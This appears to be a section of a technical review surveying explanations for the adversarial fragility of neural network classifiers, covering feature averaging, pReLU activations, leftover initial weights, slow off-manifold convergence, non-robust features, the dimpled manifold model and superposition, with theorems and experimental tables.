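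#### The starting directions

Random initialization violates the condition on the starting directions. In high dimension, a random neuron is nearly perpendicular to every center, so its cosines with two centers differ by only about 1/√d. The theorem requires a gap of constant size. When the gap is this small, noise in the training set can determine which center the neuron approaches. Min and Vidal call this early period of training a burn-in phase and have no proof for it.

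The robustness of the final network doesn't depend on which neuron approaches which center, as long as at least one neuron approaches each center, which is likely in a wide network. With five clusters per class and 100 random neurons, the probability that some center isn't the nearest center for any neuron of the right sign is about 0.04%.

To test whether the gap matters, Min and Vidal trained two pReLU networks with p = 3 on ten clusters with α = 0.1. They gave one network random starting directions, and for the other they moved each starting vector 5% of the way toward a randomly chosen center. Over 600 steps of gradient descent, both networks approached F_p, though the neurons with random directions aligned more slowly. The condition therefore seems to be a limitation of the proof.

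#### Squared loss and balanced data

The balanced dataset is a convenience, since a large random sample contains nearly equal numbers from each cluster. Squared loss is a more important restriction because classifiers usually train with the logistic loss or a similar one. The alignment result carries over, but with the exponential loss the growth equation becomes

dz/dt = 2z e^(−z),

which has no solution in closed form, and z never levels off. Without noise, z eventually grows like ln t for every cluster, so the ratio between any two clusters tends to 1 and the network still approaches a multiple of F_p.

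Margin maximization also favors the network with a separate neuron for each center. Suppose each class has five orthonormal centers and the network must output at least 1 in the correct direction at each. For a pReLU network with p = 3, the smallest possible ½‖θ‖² is 10, which separate neurons achieve. One averaging neuron per class needs 22.4, because its cosine with each center is only 0.45 and the activation cubes it. For ReLU networks, averaging needs only 4.47, while separate neurons still need 10. Long training with a classification loss should therefore not restore averaging in pReLU networks in this noise-free case, but this has not yet been proved for noisy clusters.

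### Experiments on synthetic clusters

In 2024, Min and Vidal repeated their experiment with 2,000 ReLU neurons on ten clusters, changing only the power to p = 3. In a network trained with α = 0.1, the neurons with the largest contributions pointed along individual centers instead of the two class averages, and they covered all ten centers. Min and Vidal also trained ten networks at each of several noise levels and found them close to F_p. The p = 3 network kept its accuracy under much larger perturbations than the ReLU network did, when projected gradient descent generated the perturbations under a Euclidean limit. With 20 clusters, the ReLU network became more fragile, as the 1/√K rule predicts, while the pReLU network remained robust.

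The 2025 paper tests other ways of changing the network, using 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. Min and Vidal trained each model by stochastic gradient descent from small weights. A ReLU network with 200 neurons failed to become robust, and so did:

- a ReLU network of depth 4
- a network with the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped function
- logistic regression, which is a linear classifier

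A pReLU network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as the Bayes-optimal rule. For 20 clusters, the averaging network and the linear classifier Σ_k y_k μ_k both have a radius of 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, compared with the limit of 0.71. The failure of tanh is unsurprising, since tanh is almost linear for small inputs and does not suppress weak responses.

#### The role of the normalization

Min and Vidal also removed the division by ‖w_j‖^(p−1), which leaves an ordinary cubic ReLU. The network can still represent the same functions, because the output weights can absorb the missing factor. It reached perfect training accuracy but did not become robust.

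The parameter norms suggest a reason. Without the division, doubling a neuron's weight vector multiplies its output by 8 instead of 2, so one neuron with a large weight vector can produce a large output while adding relatively little to the norm. For the 12 and 8 exact centers, ½‖θ‖² without the division is 9.8 with one averaging neuron per class and 17.5 with separate neurons. With the division, the values are 64.2 and 20, so separate neurons have the smaller norm. This comparison shows that suppressing weak responses is not enough if training still favors averaging, but it does not prove that the cubic network averaged its centers.

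The pReLU network also failed when its initial weights had a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.0001, so it still needs small initial weights on this data.

### Experiments on images

Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 neurons to distinguish odd from even MNIST digits, using images scaled to the same length. They attacked the networks with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size, and limited the change to each pixel. Robust accuracy rose with p, and accuracy on unperturbed images was slightly higher for p > 1 than for the ReLU network.

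The neurons did not learn the individual digits, however, so the theory's explanation does not apply directly. Min and Vidal instead measured the stable rank of the hidden activations, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the activation matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. It estimates how many directions the activations occupy. In a network that averages perfectly, the activations lie along only two directions, so the stable rank is at most 2. The pReLU networks had a much larger stable rank than the ReLU network, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this explains their robustness. The evidence is only a correlation, and adversarially trained networks can be robust even when their activations collapse onto a few directions.

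They then trained networks on all ten digit labels, a task without labeled superclasses. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

| Perturbation | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
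| ℓ2, 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |
| ℓ1, 5 | 50.0 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| ℓ1, 10 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

At the smaller perturbation size in each norm, most of the improvement comes from raising p from 1 to 2. In the alignment theory, neurons with p = 2 don't favor single centers, so some of the benefit probably comes from the weaker response to distant inputs rather than better alignment.

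For the last image experiment, Min and Vidal used Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 object classes, and merged the classes into ten groups without regard to meaning. They used a 152-layer ResNet already trained on ImageNet to turn each photograph into a feature vector, and trained only a two-layer network with 2,000 neurons on these vectors. Accuracy and robustness again increased with p.

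Unlike the theory, both image experiments start from ordinary initial weights, which are not small, and train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. Using Adam may affect the ReLU baseline. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) shows that on a task with Gaussian clusters, gradient descent gives a two-layer ReLU network a linear decision boundary, while Adam leads to more varied features and a boundary closer to Bayes-optimal. The comparisons between powers are still fair because all the networks used Adam, but they do not test the predictions about gradient flow.

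Min and Vidal name two attacks, projected gradient descent and APGD, which both follow the network's gradient. A high power makes many gradients very small, which can cause such attacks to miss adversarial perturbations. On synthetic clusters, the proof for F_p rules out missed perturbations as the main explanation for the measured robustness, but there is no such proof for the images. Attacks that do not use gradients would be a useful check.

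### Deep networks

None of these experiments uses pReLU inside a deep network. In the Caltech256 test, the ResNet keeps its ordinary activations, and only the small network on top of it changes. The 4-layer network in the synthetic test uses ReLU.

Stacking pReLU layers could make training unstable. Scaling a layer's input by a factor c scales its output by c^p, so three layers with p = 3 scale the final output by c^27. Min and Vidal already had to normalize the images for a single hidden layer, and a deep network would probably need normalization between layers as well. Min and Vidal also mention that Böhle and colleagues introduced a similar penalty on the angle in 2022 to make networks easier to interpret.

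The theory of alignment doesn't yet cover this case either. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey that covers the implicit bias of gradient descent, describes extending early alignment beyond two layers as largely open. It is therefore unknown whether neurons in the later layers of a pReLU network would separate subclasses, or whether that would make the whole network harder to fool.

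## Initial weight size and training time

A trained network can also be fragile because training is incomplete. The weights change slowly or keep their random starting values in directions where the data vary little or not at all. Smaller starting weights, weight decay and longer training reduce this kind of fragility, but they don't help if training converges to a fragile network.

### Directions the data never reach

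Each gradient step changes a hidden neuron's weight vector by a weighted sum of training examples. If all the examples lie in a linear subspace P, the component of the weight vector orthogonal to P keeps its initial value, however long training lasts. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that these unchanged components make the trained network vulnerable to adversarial examples.

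The model is a two-layer ReLU network without biases, with m neurons and output weights fixed at ±1/√m. Gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent trains the hidden weights on the logistic loss. The data lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ within the d-dimensional input space, which leaves ℓ directions orthogonal to the data. On the unit scale, the standard initial weights have variance 1 in each coordinate.

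The leftover components are orthogonal to every example, so they affect neither the network's outputs on the data nor which neurons are active there. They remain independent Gaussian vectors even after the rest of the network has learned the task. If k neurons are active at a point x in P, the gradient's component orthogonal to P therefore has a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

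A large gradient does not guarantee a short adversarial perturbation, so Melamed and colleagues also construct one. Let ŵ_j be the leftover component of neuron j and s_j the sign of its output weight. The perturbation z points along Σ_j s_j ŵ_j or in the opposite direction, depending on the current prediction. To change a positive prediction, z must lower the inputs of neurons with positive output weights and raise the inputs of those with negative ones. Neuron j's own term changes its input in proportion to ‖ŵ_j‖² ≈ ℓ, while the other m − 1 terms together add about √(ℓm), with a random sign. When ℓ is much larger than m, the neuron's own term dominates and every neuron's input moves in the intended direction.

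Theorem 5.1 states that, with high probability, this perturbation changes the prediction at x and has a length of at most

8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/k′)/√ℓ,

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current prediction. The length shrinks as the number of unused directions grows. For a quarter of the neurons, k′ = m/4, the bound is about 45 |f(x)|/√ℓ. If half of the neurons are active, a linear approximation gives only √2 |f(x)|/√ℓ. For a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, with nearly all directions unused and an output of 5, this estimate is about 1.8% of the image's length.

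The direction of z is the same for every input in P, so it is a universal perturbation. Like the universal direction of a random network, it depends on the starting weights and should not transfer. It differs from the perturbations in the clustered model, which combine the directions of the cluster centers. A perturbation orthogonal to P moves the input away from every example of both classes, and projecting the input onto P before classifying it would remove the perturbation.

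#### What the theorem requires

The theorem places no limit on the number of examples or their arrangement within P, and it does not require training to converge. Its main restriction is on the width:

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d).

With 784 input dimensions, as in MNIST, this allows at most three neurons. A network with 100 neurons needs about 64,000 unused directions. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a technical limitation of the proof, and the bound on the gradient holds without it. They leave curved data sets as an open problem. In such data sets, the orthogonal directions change from point to point, so an example in one place can train a component that is orthogonal to the data elsewhere.

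In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) also attribute perturbations off the data to the gap between the dimensions of the data and the input space.

### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

Smaller starting weights make the leftover components smaller, because those components come from the start of training. If each weight starts with standard deviation β on the unit scale, the gradient orthogonal to P is at most β√(2kℓ/m) long, with high probability. Melamed and colleagues choose β = 1/√(2d), which limits this length to 1. If the output at x is of order 1, then by a gradient-based estimate an attacker needs a perturbation about as long as the input.

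This result bounds the gradient only at x, but a short calculation extends the bound to larger perturbations. A perturbation z orthogonal to P changes neuron j's input by ŵ_j·z. Together, these changes alter the output by at most about β(√m + √ℓ)‖z‖. If the network is no wider than the input dimension, z must therefore have length at least about 0.7 |f(x)| to change the prediction.

The other remedy is ℓ2 regularization, or weight decay, which adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss for the hidden weights. In directions orthogonal to the data, the gradient comes only from this penalty, so each step multiplies the weights' components in those directions by 1 − ηλ. After T steps they are (1 − ηλ)^T times their original size. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and d = 784, about 74,000 steps shrink them as much as the smaller initialization does.

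Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks by dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors. They trained on random points on a sphere in 28 of 784 dimensions and, separately, on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, then attacked 200 points with projected gradient descent. Smaller initial weights increased the perturbation length needed for unrestricted attacks and attacks orthogonal to the data, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

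*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports a similar effect on Cora and CiteSeer, two citation networks in which each document is a node. Larger starting weights loosened the paper's theoretical bound on the effect of an attack and made the trained models easier to attack.

Leftover components of the initial weights can also matter for noisy clusters, because n training examples span at most n dimensions and gradient descent doesn't change the weights in the remaining directions. In Li and colleagues' feature-averaging experiment, 1,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions left at least 2,072 directions untrained. But the initial weights had a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵, so the leftover part of a weight vector was less than 1% as long as the learned part, which is too small to explain that network's fragility.

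### Directions in which the data vary only slightly

Real images do not lie exactly in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, and 98 account for 90% in CIFAR-10. The remaining directions, 698 in MNIST and 2,974 in CIFAR-10, contain the other 10%. The high-variance directions therefore have, on average, about 70 times the variance of the remaining ones in MNIST and about 270 times in CIFAR-10.

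Training changes the weights in these weaker directions slowly. Suppose a feature has the values s and −s in the two classes, and a linear classifier must get a fixed output from it. The gradient for the feature's weight is proportional to s, while the required weight is proportional to 1/s. The number of steps therefore grows like 1/s², so a feature one tenth as large takes about 100 times as long to learn. A larger step size would speed this up but make the weights of the strong features overshoot.

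In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose that this slow learning is a cause of fragility. They call high-variance directions on-manifold and low-variance directions off-manifold. The 2024 preprint, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, illustrates the idea with birds and insects. Wing length separates most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. To separate the rest, a classifier must also use a weaker feature, the presence of a beak. If it has barely learned that feature, its decision boundary can separate all the training birds from the training insects and still lie very close to some of them.

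Unlike in the subspace theorem, the problem here is that the weights have not yet learned a component they need. If the strong features alone separate the classes, the classifier does not need the weak ones to tell the classes apart.

#### The convergence theorems

Haldar and colleagues prove their results for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. Both classes are uniform distributions on boxes that overlap in the on-manifold directions but not in the off-manifold ones. Let σ∥ and σ⊥ be the standard deviations within a class in the two kinds of direction. According to their Theorem 4.2, bringing the weights within δ of the optimum takes a number of steps of order

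- ln(1/δ) on the manifold
- (σ∥/σ⊥)² ln(1/δ) off the manifold.

This formula cannot be right when σ⊥ is very small. If every bird has a beak and no insect does, the feature has no variance within either class, and the formula predicts that the network never learns it. But the difference between the classes still produces a gradient, and the 1/s² estimate gives a finite time. The training time depends on the feature's overall size, which includes the distance between the class averages.

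Another theorem shows how the loss can become low before the network learns the weak features. If a fraction ν of the examples falls in the overlap, a classifier that uses only the strong features can do no better than guess on them, at a loss of ln 2 each. Its average loss can still fall quickly to about ν ln 2, which is 0.007 when ν is 1%. Reducing it further requires the weak features. Haldar and colleagues call this the illusion of convergence.

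The theory also offers an explanation for why adversarial training works. Perturbing the examples in all directions increases their variance off the manifold, which should speed up learning there.

### Experiments with longer training

Haldar and colleagues tested whether better convergence improves robustness by training convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, and accuracy on unperturbed test images hardly changed after that, but robust accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks kept rising.

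They compared Adam with a version that also used KFAC, an approximate second-order method. Second-order methods estimate the curvature of the loss and take larger steps in flat directions, so they should learn weak features faster. Robust accuracy did rise much faster with KFAC. It reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. They cite earlier work that found 3.5% for an ordinarily trained MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs with Adam alone gave about 60% against changes of up to 8/255, more than the 47% they cite for an adversarially trained network.

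However, KFAC can't remove the leftover components in the subspace theorem, because the gradient is zero in directions where the data have no variance, and rescaling a zero gradient has no effect.

These robust accuracies are probably too high. Long training makes a network so confident that the gradient of its loss can round to zero, and projected gradient descent can then miss small adversarial perturbations. Haldar and colleagues do not report using an attack that avoids this problem.

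Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, using AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that, for images, includes one that doesn't use gradients. Robustness still appeared late in training in several architectures, but they measured it at much smaller perturbation sizes than Haldar and colleagues did. They used 0.03 on MNIST, one tenth of the earlier size, and 0.0025 on CIFAR-10, about one twelfth. The late improvement is therefore real, but nobody has confirmed its size for larger perturbations.

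The effect has appeared in many networks. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) named it delayed robustness in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. In one of their experiments, robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly equaled ordinary accuracy after 200,000.

By contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that standard training increases the smallest margin in the training set but greatly reduces the average margin. Maximizing the smallest margin can therefore leave typical examples easier to attack.

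#### Batch normalization and other explanations

Longer training did not help Haldar and colleagues' networks when they included batch normalization, which rescales each hidden unit's values using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. They point to a 2023 result by Cao and colleagues that batch normalization in linear models favors equal margins for all examples instead of the largest possible minimum margin. This explanation is untested in deep ReLU networks. Fahradyan and colleagues left batch normalization out of their ResNet because Humayun and colleagues had found that it undoes delayed robustness. Layer normalization, which rescales the values within one example, did not prevent delayed robustness in their transformers.

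Delayed robustness may also have a cause other than slow learning off the manifold. Fahradyan and colleagues attribute it to massive activations, a few hidden values far larger than the rest. These move an example's hidden representation away from the points where ReLUs switch on or off, so the network is linear over a larger region around the example. In a small vision transformer, setting the four largest activations to zero reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 40% to 22%, while zeroing four random activations reduced it only to 39%. However, zeroing the largest ones also lowered ordinary accuracy from 72% to 59%, so part of the drop in robustness may reflect general damage to the network.

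The effect of weight decay is also less simple in deep networks than in the subspace theorem. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, Humayun and colleagues found that weight decay postpones the late changes that accompany delayed robustness. It shrinks unused components, but it also limits the growth of the weights the network uses.

### How slowly the decision boundary settles

The theorems of Haldar and colleagues assume that the weights stay within a bounded region, where the loss has a finite optimum. Without this restriction, the weights grow forever on separable data, and the decision boundary can settle very slowly, as in the two-neuron example of Smorodinsky and colleagues. Their network is

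f(x) = max(0, w_1 x + b_1) − max(0, w_2 x + b_2),

trained with the exponential loss on the point 1 with label +1 and the point −1 with label −1. The best threshold, 0, is at distance 1 from both points.

#### Deriving the threshold

Once the loss is below 1/2, the network classifies both points correctly. After finitely many more steps, the first neuron is active only at 1 and the second only at −1. The confidences at the two points are then q_1 = w_1 + b_1 and q_2 = b_2 − w_2. Each step of gradient descent

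- raises w_1 and b_1 by (η/2)e^(−q_1)
- lowers w_2 and raises b_2 by (η/2)e^(−q_2).

The quantities A = w_1 − b_1 and B = w_2 + b_2 therefore never change. The threshold x* is where both neurons have the same output:

x* = (b_2 − b_1)/(w_1 − w_2) = (A + B + q_2 − q_1)/(A − B + q_1 + q_2).

Each confidence grows by ηe^(−q) per step, so after t steps it is approximately ln(e^(q(0)) + ηt), where q(0) is its initial value. The difference between the two confidences vanishes and their sum approaches 2 ln(ηt), which gives

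x* ≈ (A + B)/(A − B + 2 ln(ηt)).

This gives the 1/ln t rate unless A + B is zero. Gradient flow follows the same formula with ηt as time, so smaller steps would not remove the delay. The delay arises because the gradients shrink exponentially as confidence grows.

#### Numbers for one starting point

The table follows a network that starts with w_1 = 2.8, w_2 = −0.3 and zero biases, using η = 0.1 and the approximation for the confidences.

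| Steps | Loss | Threshold x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.027 | 0.203 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.147 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁵ | 0.096 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁸ | 0.063 |

The network starts with the best possible threshold because its biases are zero. Training first moves the threshold away from this value because the point with the lower confidence has the larger gradient. It then brings the threshold back very slowly. The gap at step 10,000 does not halve until about step 53 million, and reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 10⁵⁴ steps.

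This start is more unbalanced than most. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with zero biases and random weights of variance 2. Training succeeded in 2,368, all of which started with w_1 positive and w_2 negative. Their formula for the distribution of A + B implies that about 4% of successful runs are more unbalanced than the example. For a typical run, the gap after 10,000 steps at η = 0.1 would be about 0.05.

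The logarithmic rate makes the exact optimum unreachable in practice, but even in the unbalanced example, the smallest distance from a training point to the threshold never falls below about 0.8, compared with the optimum of 1. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics can arise in part of the network. They do not show how much this would reduce the robustness of larger networks.

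#### Faster convergence

The constants A and B come from components of the initial weights that training leaves unchanged, as in the subspace theorem. If we treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1, the first neuron trains only on the example (1, 1). The component of its weights along (1, −1), which determines A, therefore never changes. The gap closes only because the learned part of the weights keeps growing.

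Weight decay on all four parameters should therefore help here too, since it multiplies A and B by 1 − ηλ at every step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the same equations give a gap of 0.01 after about 61,000 steps, compared with 10⁵⁴ steps without weight decay.

Another approach is to divide the step size by the loss, which compensates for the shrinking gradients. Earlier work cited by Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that this improves the rate from 1/ln t to 1/t in linear models. In the example above, it would reduce the gap to 0.01 in about 1,200 steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps can overshoot or permanently deactivate neurons in a ReLU network, but Lyu and Li successfully used a loss-based learning rate in their long training runs on MNIST.

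### When longer training helps

Longer training makes a network more robust only if the network it converges to is more robust than the current one. In the two-point problem, the limit is the best possible classifier. In the subspace problem, the limit is also robust to perturbations off the data. If training fits the data and continues forever, the learned weights grow without bound while the leftover components stay fixed in size, so their share of the weights shrinks to zero. On orthogonal clusters, by contrast, the margin theorems show that the limit of an ordinary ReLU network is fragile.

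A linear classifier trained on K orthonormal cluster centers combines both effects. Suppose its weight vector starts with a component of length R orthogonal to all the centers and no component along them. After training has raised the confidence at every center to a, the weight vector is a Σ_k y_k μ_k plus the leftover component, and the robust radius at the centers is

a/√(Ka² + R²) = 1/√(K + R²/a²).

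With the exponential loss, gradient flow reaches confidence a at time K(e^a − 1). The table shows the radius for ten clusters with R = 0 and with R = 22, the typical gradient length of a random two-layer network in 1,000 dimensions.

| Confidence a | Training time | Radius, R = 22 | Radius, R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.045 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.185 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 220,000 | 0.260 | 0.316 |
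| 20 | 4.9 billion | 0.299 | 0.316 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 0.316 | 0.316 |

Longer training makes the classifier several times more robust when the starting weights are large. When they are very small, the robustness radius is 0.316 from the beginning and does not change. The radius stays well below the attainable 0.707 in both cases.

Small initial weights thus remove the leftover components, but they do not prevent feature averaging in ReLU networks. Leftover components may also partly explain why Min and Vidal's pReLU network did not become robust when it started from large weights.

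The limit is unknown for image classifiers. The late rise in robust accuracy implies that training past the usual stopping point could make networks more robust, but it does not show how close the limit is to the best attainable robustness.

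## Other explanations, and evidence from real networks

Small initial weights and longer training remove only part of the adversarial vulnerability of image classifiers, and researchers have proposed several other causes. Some can act alongside feature averaging, and others are much the same effect described in different terms.

### Local linearity

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are fragile because they are nearly linear around each input. In a linear function of many inputs, small changes add up if each has the same sign as its weight. With 3,072 pixel values and Gaussian weights, such a change moves the output about 44 times as far as an equally large change with random signs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that for a linear classifier with d inputs, the random noise needed to change the classification is larger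 than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d.

Linearity explains why random noise rarely fools a network, but not why the network is less robust than it could be. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that even optimal classifiers can be fooled by adversarial perturbations smaller than the random ones they withstand. On clustered data in 1,000 dimensions, the nearest-center rule fails under an adversarial perturbation of length 0.71, while random noise must have a length of about 22 to have a similar effect. Exact linearity would also make a single gradient step as effective as many, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes that attacks with many steps work better in practice.

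Local linearity is compatible with feature averaging. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the averaging theorem explains why its slope near the data is so steep compared with its output.

### Predictive but non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain features that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes a two-class version of their best-known experiment. A network first learns to distinguish cats from guacamole. An attack then changes every training image slightly so that the network assigns it to the other class. A new network trains only on these changed images, each labeled with that other class. It never sees a recognizable cat labeled "cat", yet it classifies many unmodified cats correctly.

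The clustered model reproduces this result. Let the centers μ_k be orthonormal with labels y_k, and let z = Σ_k y_k μ_k. Moving each center to

μ_k − (2/K) y_k z

reverses the sign of z·μ_k, and the change has length 2/√K. Now train a linear classifier from zero on the moved centers with the reversed labels −y_k. Its first gradient step is proportional to −z + 2z = z, and by symmetry it stays on that line. The result classifies every original center correctly.

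The direction z is thus a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, so their account is compatible with feature averaging. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragile feature to the images, whereas in the clustered model the data also provide a robust feature for every cluster, and training combines these features into a fragile one. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which networks trained on robust features remained vulnerable to stronger attacks, which suggests that the data are not the only cause.

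#### How adversarial training changes the features

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) proved a theorem based on the idea of non-robust features. They divide each image into patches and give each class a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v. A few patches contain αu plus noise, and many contain βv plus noise, where α is much larger than β. Each feature lies along a different coordinate axis. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, which is about the size of β and therefore enough to erase v but not u.

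The network is convolutional, so each neuron applies the same weights to every patch, and the network adds up the responses. Its activation is a smoothed ReLU that is cubic for small positive inputs. Early in training, the amounts A of u and B of v in a neuron's weights therefore grow approximately as

dA/dt ∝ A² Σ α³,  dB/dt ∝ B² Σ β³,

where the sums run over the patches containing each feature. Li and Li assume that the second sum is much larger. The non-robust feature then takes off first and fits the data before the neuron has learned much of u. In their simulation, one patch had α = 2 and fifteen had β = 1, so the sums were 8 and 15.

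Adversarial training begins in the same way. But once the network relies on v, the attack erases v from the training examples, and B stops growing. The attack only weakens u, so A keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, this happened after about 150 epochs, and robust accuracy was zero until then.

Li and Li prove that ordinary training leads to almost zero robust accuracy and adversarial training to almost perfect robust accuracy. The second claim seems too strong, because an attacker can also add ε of another class's robust feature to every patch. In the simulation, with ε = 1.2 and 16 patches, this adds 19.2 in total, compared with 2 from the image's own robust feature. The assumption that makes non-robust features grow faster also makes this attack succeed, because both depend on many weak patches outweighing a few strong ones. The attack used in training does not reveal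 the problem because it only lowers the output for the correct class. The growth equations still explain why adversarial training shifts learning from the non-robust features v to the robust features u.

Li and Li also tested networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They made two modified versions of each dataset by adjusting images until their hidden representations matched those of real images. The first version used representations from an ordinarily trained network, and the second used those from an adversarially trained network. During ordinary training, new networks mostly learned to classify the first version, and adversarial training strengthened learning on the second. But ordinarily trained networks may recognize the first version simply because it was made with another ordinarily trained network.

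In both this theory and feature averaging, a network becomes fragile by adding up many weak signals. In this theory, the weak signals are non-robust features already in the data, whereas in the clustered model each cluster center is a strong signal on its own.

### The dimpled manifold model

Natural images lie near a surface, the image manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. According to Shamir and colleagues, training first moves the decision boundary close to this whole surface, then bends it slightly so that the two classes fall on opposite sides. These shallow bends, or dimples, are enough to separate the classes because the network's output changes steeply in the directions perpendicular to the surface. A short step in one of these directions crosses the boundary, and it looks like noise because it doesn't follow the visible differences between the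 classes.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in two-layer networks trained on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. They note that this distance was already small before training, so the experiment shows only part of the predicted movement.

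They also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the directions along the surface at each image. In the examples they present from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the part of an adversarial perturbation perpendicular to the surface was on its own almost enough to change the prediction. The part along the surface had little effect, although it often resembled a meaningful change, such as closing the loop of a 6 to make a 0.

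These measurements do not distinguish the model from feature averaging. An averaging attack moves an example toward all the clusters of the other class at once. The surface estimated at that example describes only nearby variation, so most of this movement would count as perpendicular to it. The two explanations differ in where the steep slope comes from. If the data lie exactly in a linear subspace, at least some of the slope must come from the random initialization, as in the subspace theorem of Melamed and colleagues.

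In Shamir and colleagues' explanation of the relabeling experiment, the attack moves the images across the boundary, and training on them with the new labels produces almost the same boundary again. They leave open why perturbations transfer between networks.

### Interference between features in superposition

A layer holds features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The features cannot all have orthogonal directions, so activating one also changes the network's estimate of others. This interference is usually small on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate them in any combination.

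For example, suppose that four inputs measure the evidence for four classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest input. A two-dimensional layer can represent classes 1 and 3 by opposite directions, and likewise classes 2 and 4. It then preserves only x_1 − x_3 and x_2 − x_4. Starting from (1, 0, 0, 0), an attacker can change the input to (2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but its output is now tied with that of class 2. This change has length 0.58, whereas a tie would require a change of length 0.71 if the layer had four dimensions.

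*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension in small networks, but cautions against assuming that superposition causes adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. They found that changing the amount of superposition in small models changed their robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition both in small models and in a ResNet18.

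*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in two-layer linear networks on a task like the example above. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at a perturbation size of 0.2.

| Layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
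| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

They also found that the perturbations from projected gradient descent had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction their theory predicts. This is weaker evidence, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two outputs, which gradient attacks on a linear network would follow with or without superposition.

In the transfer experiments, when the inputs were independent of each other, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for neighboring classes tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. The data can therefore determine which perturbations transfer, as in the clustered model.

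#### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, which are image classifiers without convolutions, and trained the models on CIFAR-10. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlap between the class directions predicted how an attack changed the outputs of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

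However, the width of the layer had little effect on vulnerability. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. On unperturbed images it was 57.6% and 89.1%, so the narrow network kept 20% of its correct predictions under attack and the wide one kept 15%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that low capacity does not explain the vulnerability. From the same results, superposition in this layer does not seem to explain it either, although it affects the direction of the attacks.

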